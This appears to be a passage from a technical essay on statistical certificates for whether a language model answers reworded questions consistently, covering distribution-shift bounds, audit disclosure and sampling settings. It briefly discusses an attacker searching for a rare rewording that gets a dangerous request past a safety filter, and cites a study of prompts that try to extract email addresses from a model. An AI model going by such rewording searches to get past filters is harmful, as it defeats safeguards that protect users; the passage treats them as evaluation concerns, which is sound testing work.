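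People who use a model don't draw their wordings from the tester's paraphraser. Let Q(z) be the probability of a pair of wordings z in the test, and R(z) its probability among real users asking the same question in different words. Let v(z) be the chance that the model's answers to the pair count as different. The violation rates are

V_Q = Σ Q(z) v(z) and V_R = Σ R(z) v(z)

and the difference between them is

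V_R − V_Q = Σ [R(z) − Q(z)] v(z)

Since v(z) is between 0 and 1, this is largest when the model fails on every pair that is more common among users than in the test, and on no others. The sum is then the total variation distance between the two distributions, T(Q, R). So

V_R ≤ V_Q + T(Q, R)

Suppose 30% of users' pairs contain a wording that the paraphraser never produces, and the other 70% match the test exactly. The distance is 0.3. A certificate that the tested rate is at most 1% then guarantees only that the users' rate is at most 31%. The users' rate may be much lower, but the test provides no evidence about that 30% of pairs.

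The distance between the paraphraser's distribution and the users' is usually unknown, and small formatting habits can make it very large. If the paraphraser always uses capital letters and question marks and most users don't, the two distributions hardly overlap, so the distance is close to 1 and the bound is useless. Assuming that question marks don't affect the answers may be reasonable, but it is itself a claim about invariance.

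Testers can sometimes show that the distance is large. If a classifier is given equal numbers of test pairs and users' pairs and tells them apart with accuracy a, the distance is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 90% means a distance of at least 0.8. A classifier that does no better than chance doesn't prove the distance is small, because a better classifier might tell the pairs apart.

Drawing the test pairs from real users' questions is safer. People would still have to decide which questions ask the same thing, and the result would apply only while users kept asking in similar ways.

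### One bad wording

A low average rate can still mean many failures. At a rate of 1%, a service that receives a million pairs of reworded questions a day would give inconsistent answers to 10,000 of them.

The average is even less useful for predicting what happens when someone is looking for a failure. Suppose one in 1,000 of a paraphraser's rewordings makes a safety filter accept a dangerous request. A test of 300 random rewordings has a 74% chance of missing all of these, but an attacker can keep trying and needs to find only one. Anyone can then copy that wording, so its rarity in the paraphraser's output offers no protection.

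The original formula must hold for all x and y, so one bad pair refutes it, however rare. A statistical certificate weakens this requirement to at least 99% of pairs drawn in this way. This may be enough for a service that answers harmless factual questions. For a safety filter, a tester should also search for the worst wording.

Search has the opposite weakness to sampling, since a search that finds no changed answers gives no upper bound. It also depends more on the filter, because a search that rewards changed answers can exploit the filter's mistakes, like the paraphraser that Yu and colleagues trained to cause errors. People therefore need to read the pairs that a search produces, which is practical when there are only a few.

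### What a certificate should disclose

Since the bound depends on every part of the test, a certificate should describe each part well enough for someone else to repeat it. An invented example might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| Questions | 300 drawn at random from a public list of 5,000 about medicines |
| Generator | the paraphraser's name, version and full prompt |
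| Filter | entailment in both directions above 0.75; 22% of rewordings rejected |
| Audit result | two pharmacists read 100 accepted pairs and rejected 4 |
| Judge | name, version and instructions; missed 3 of 40 planted contradictions |
| Sampling settings | temperature 0.7, low reasoning setting, one run per wording |
| Model version | dated release, with its hidden instructions |
| Result | no violations in 300 pairs; no earlier runs |

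The audit's estimate also needs a confidence interval. If the pharmacists reject 4 pairs out of 100, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper bound of about 9% on the share of faulty pairs. The share of rewordings that the filter rejected also matters, because a filter that rejects most of them may have kept only the easiest.

Sampling settings can greatly change the result. Chaudhary and colleagues measured how often a small Qwen-3 model kept email addresses private when prompts tried to extract them. When they sampled one reply per prompt at the model's default settings, the interval for this rate was 94% to 99%. When they instead bounded the total probability of every reply the model could generate, it was 52% to 76% on average. The default settings apparently made many revealing replies less likely, so a certificate based on them may not hold for a user who changes the settings.

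The model version should include the software and hardware where possible. Cordeiro and colleagues note that running calculations in parallel can change the order in which a computer rounds numbers, which can change the output. Larger changes are more likely to come from the company that runs the model. If the company updates the model or its hidden instructions, the old certificate no longer applies, and users may be unable to tell.
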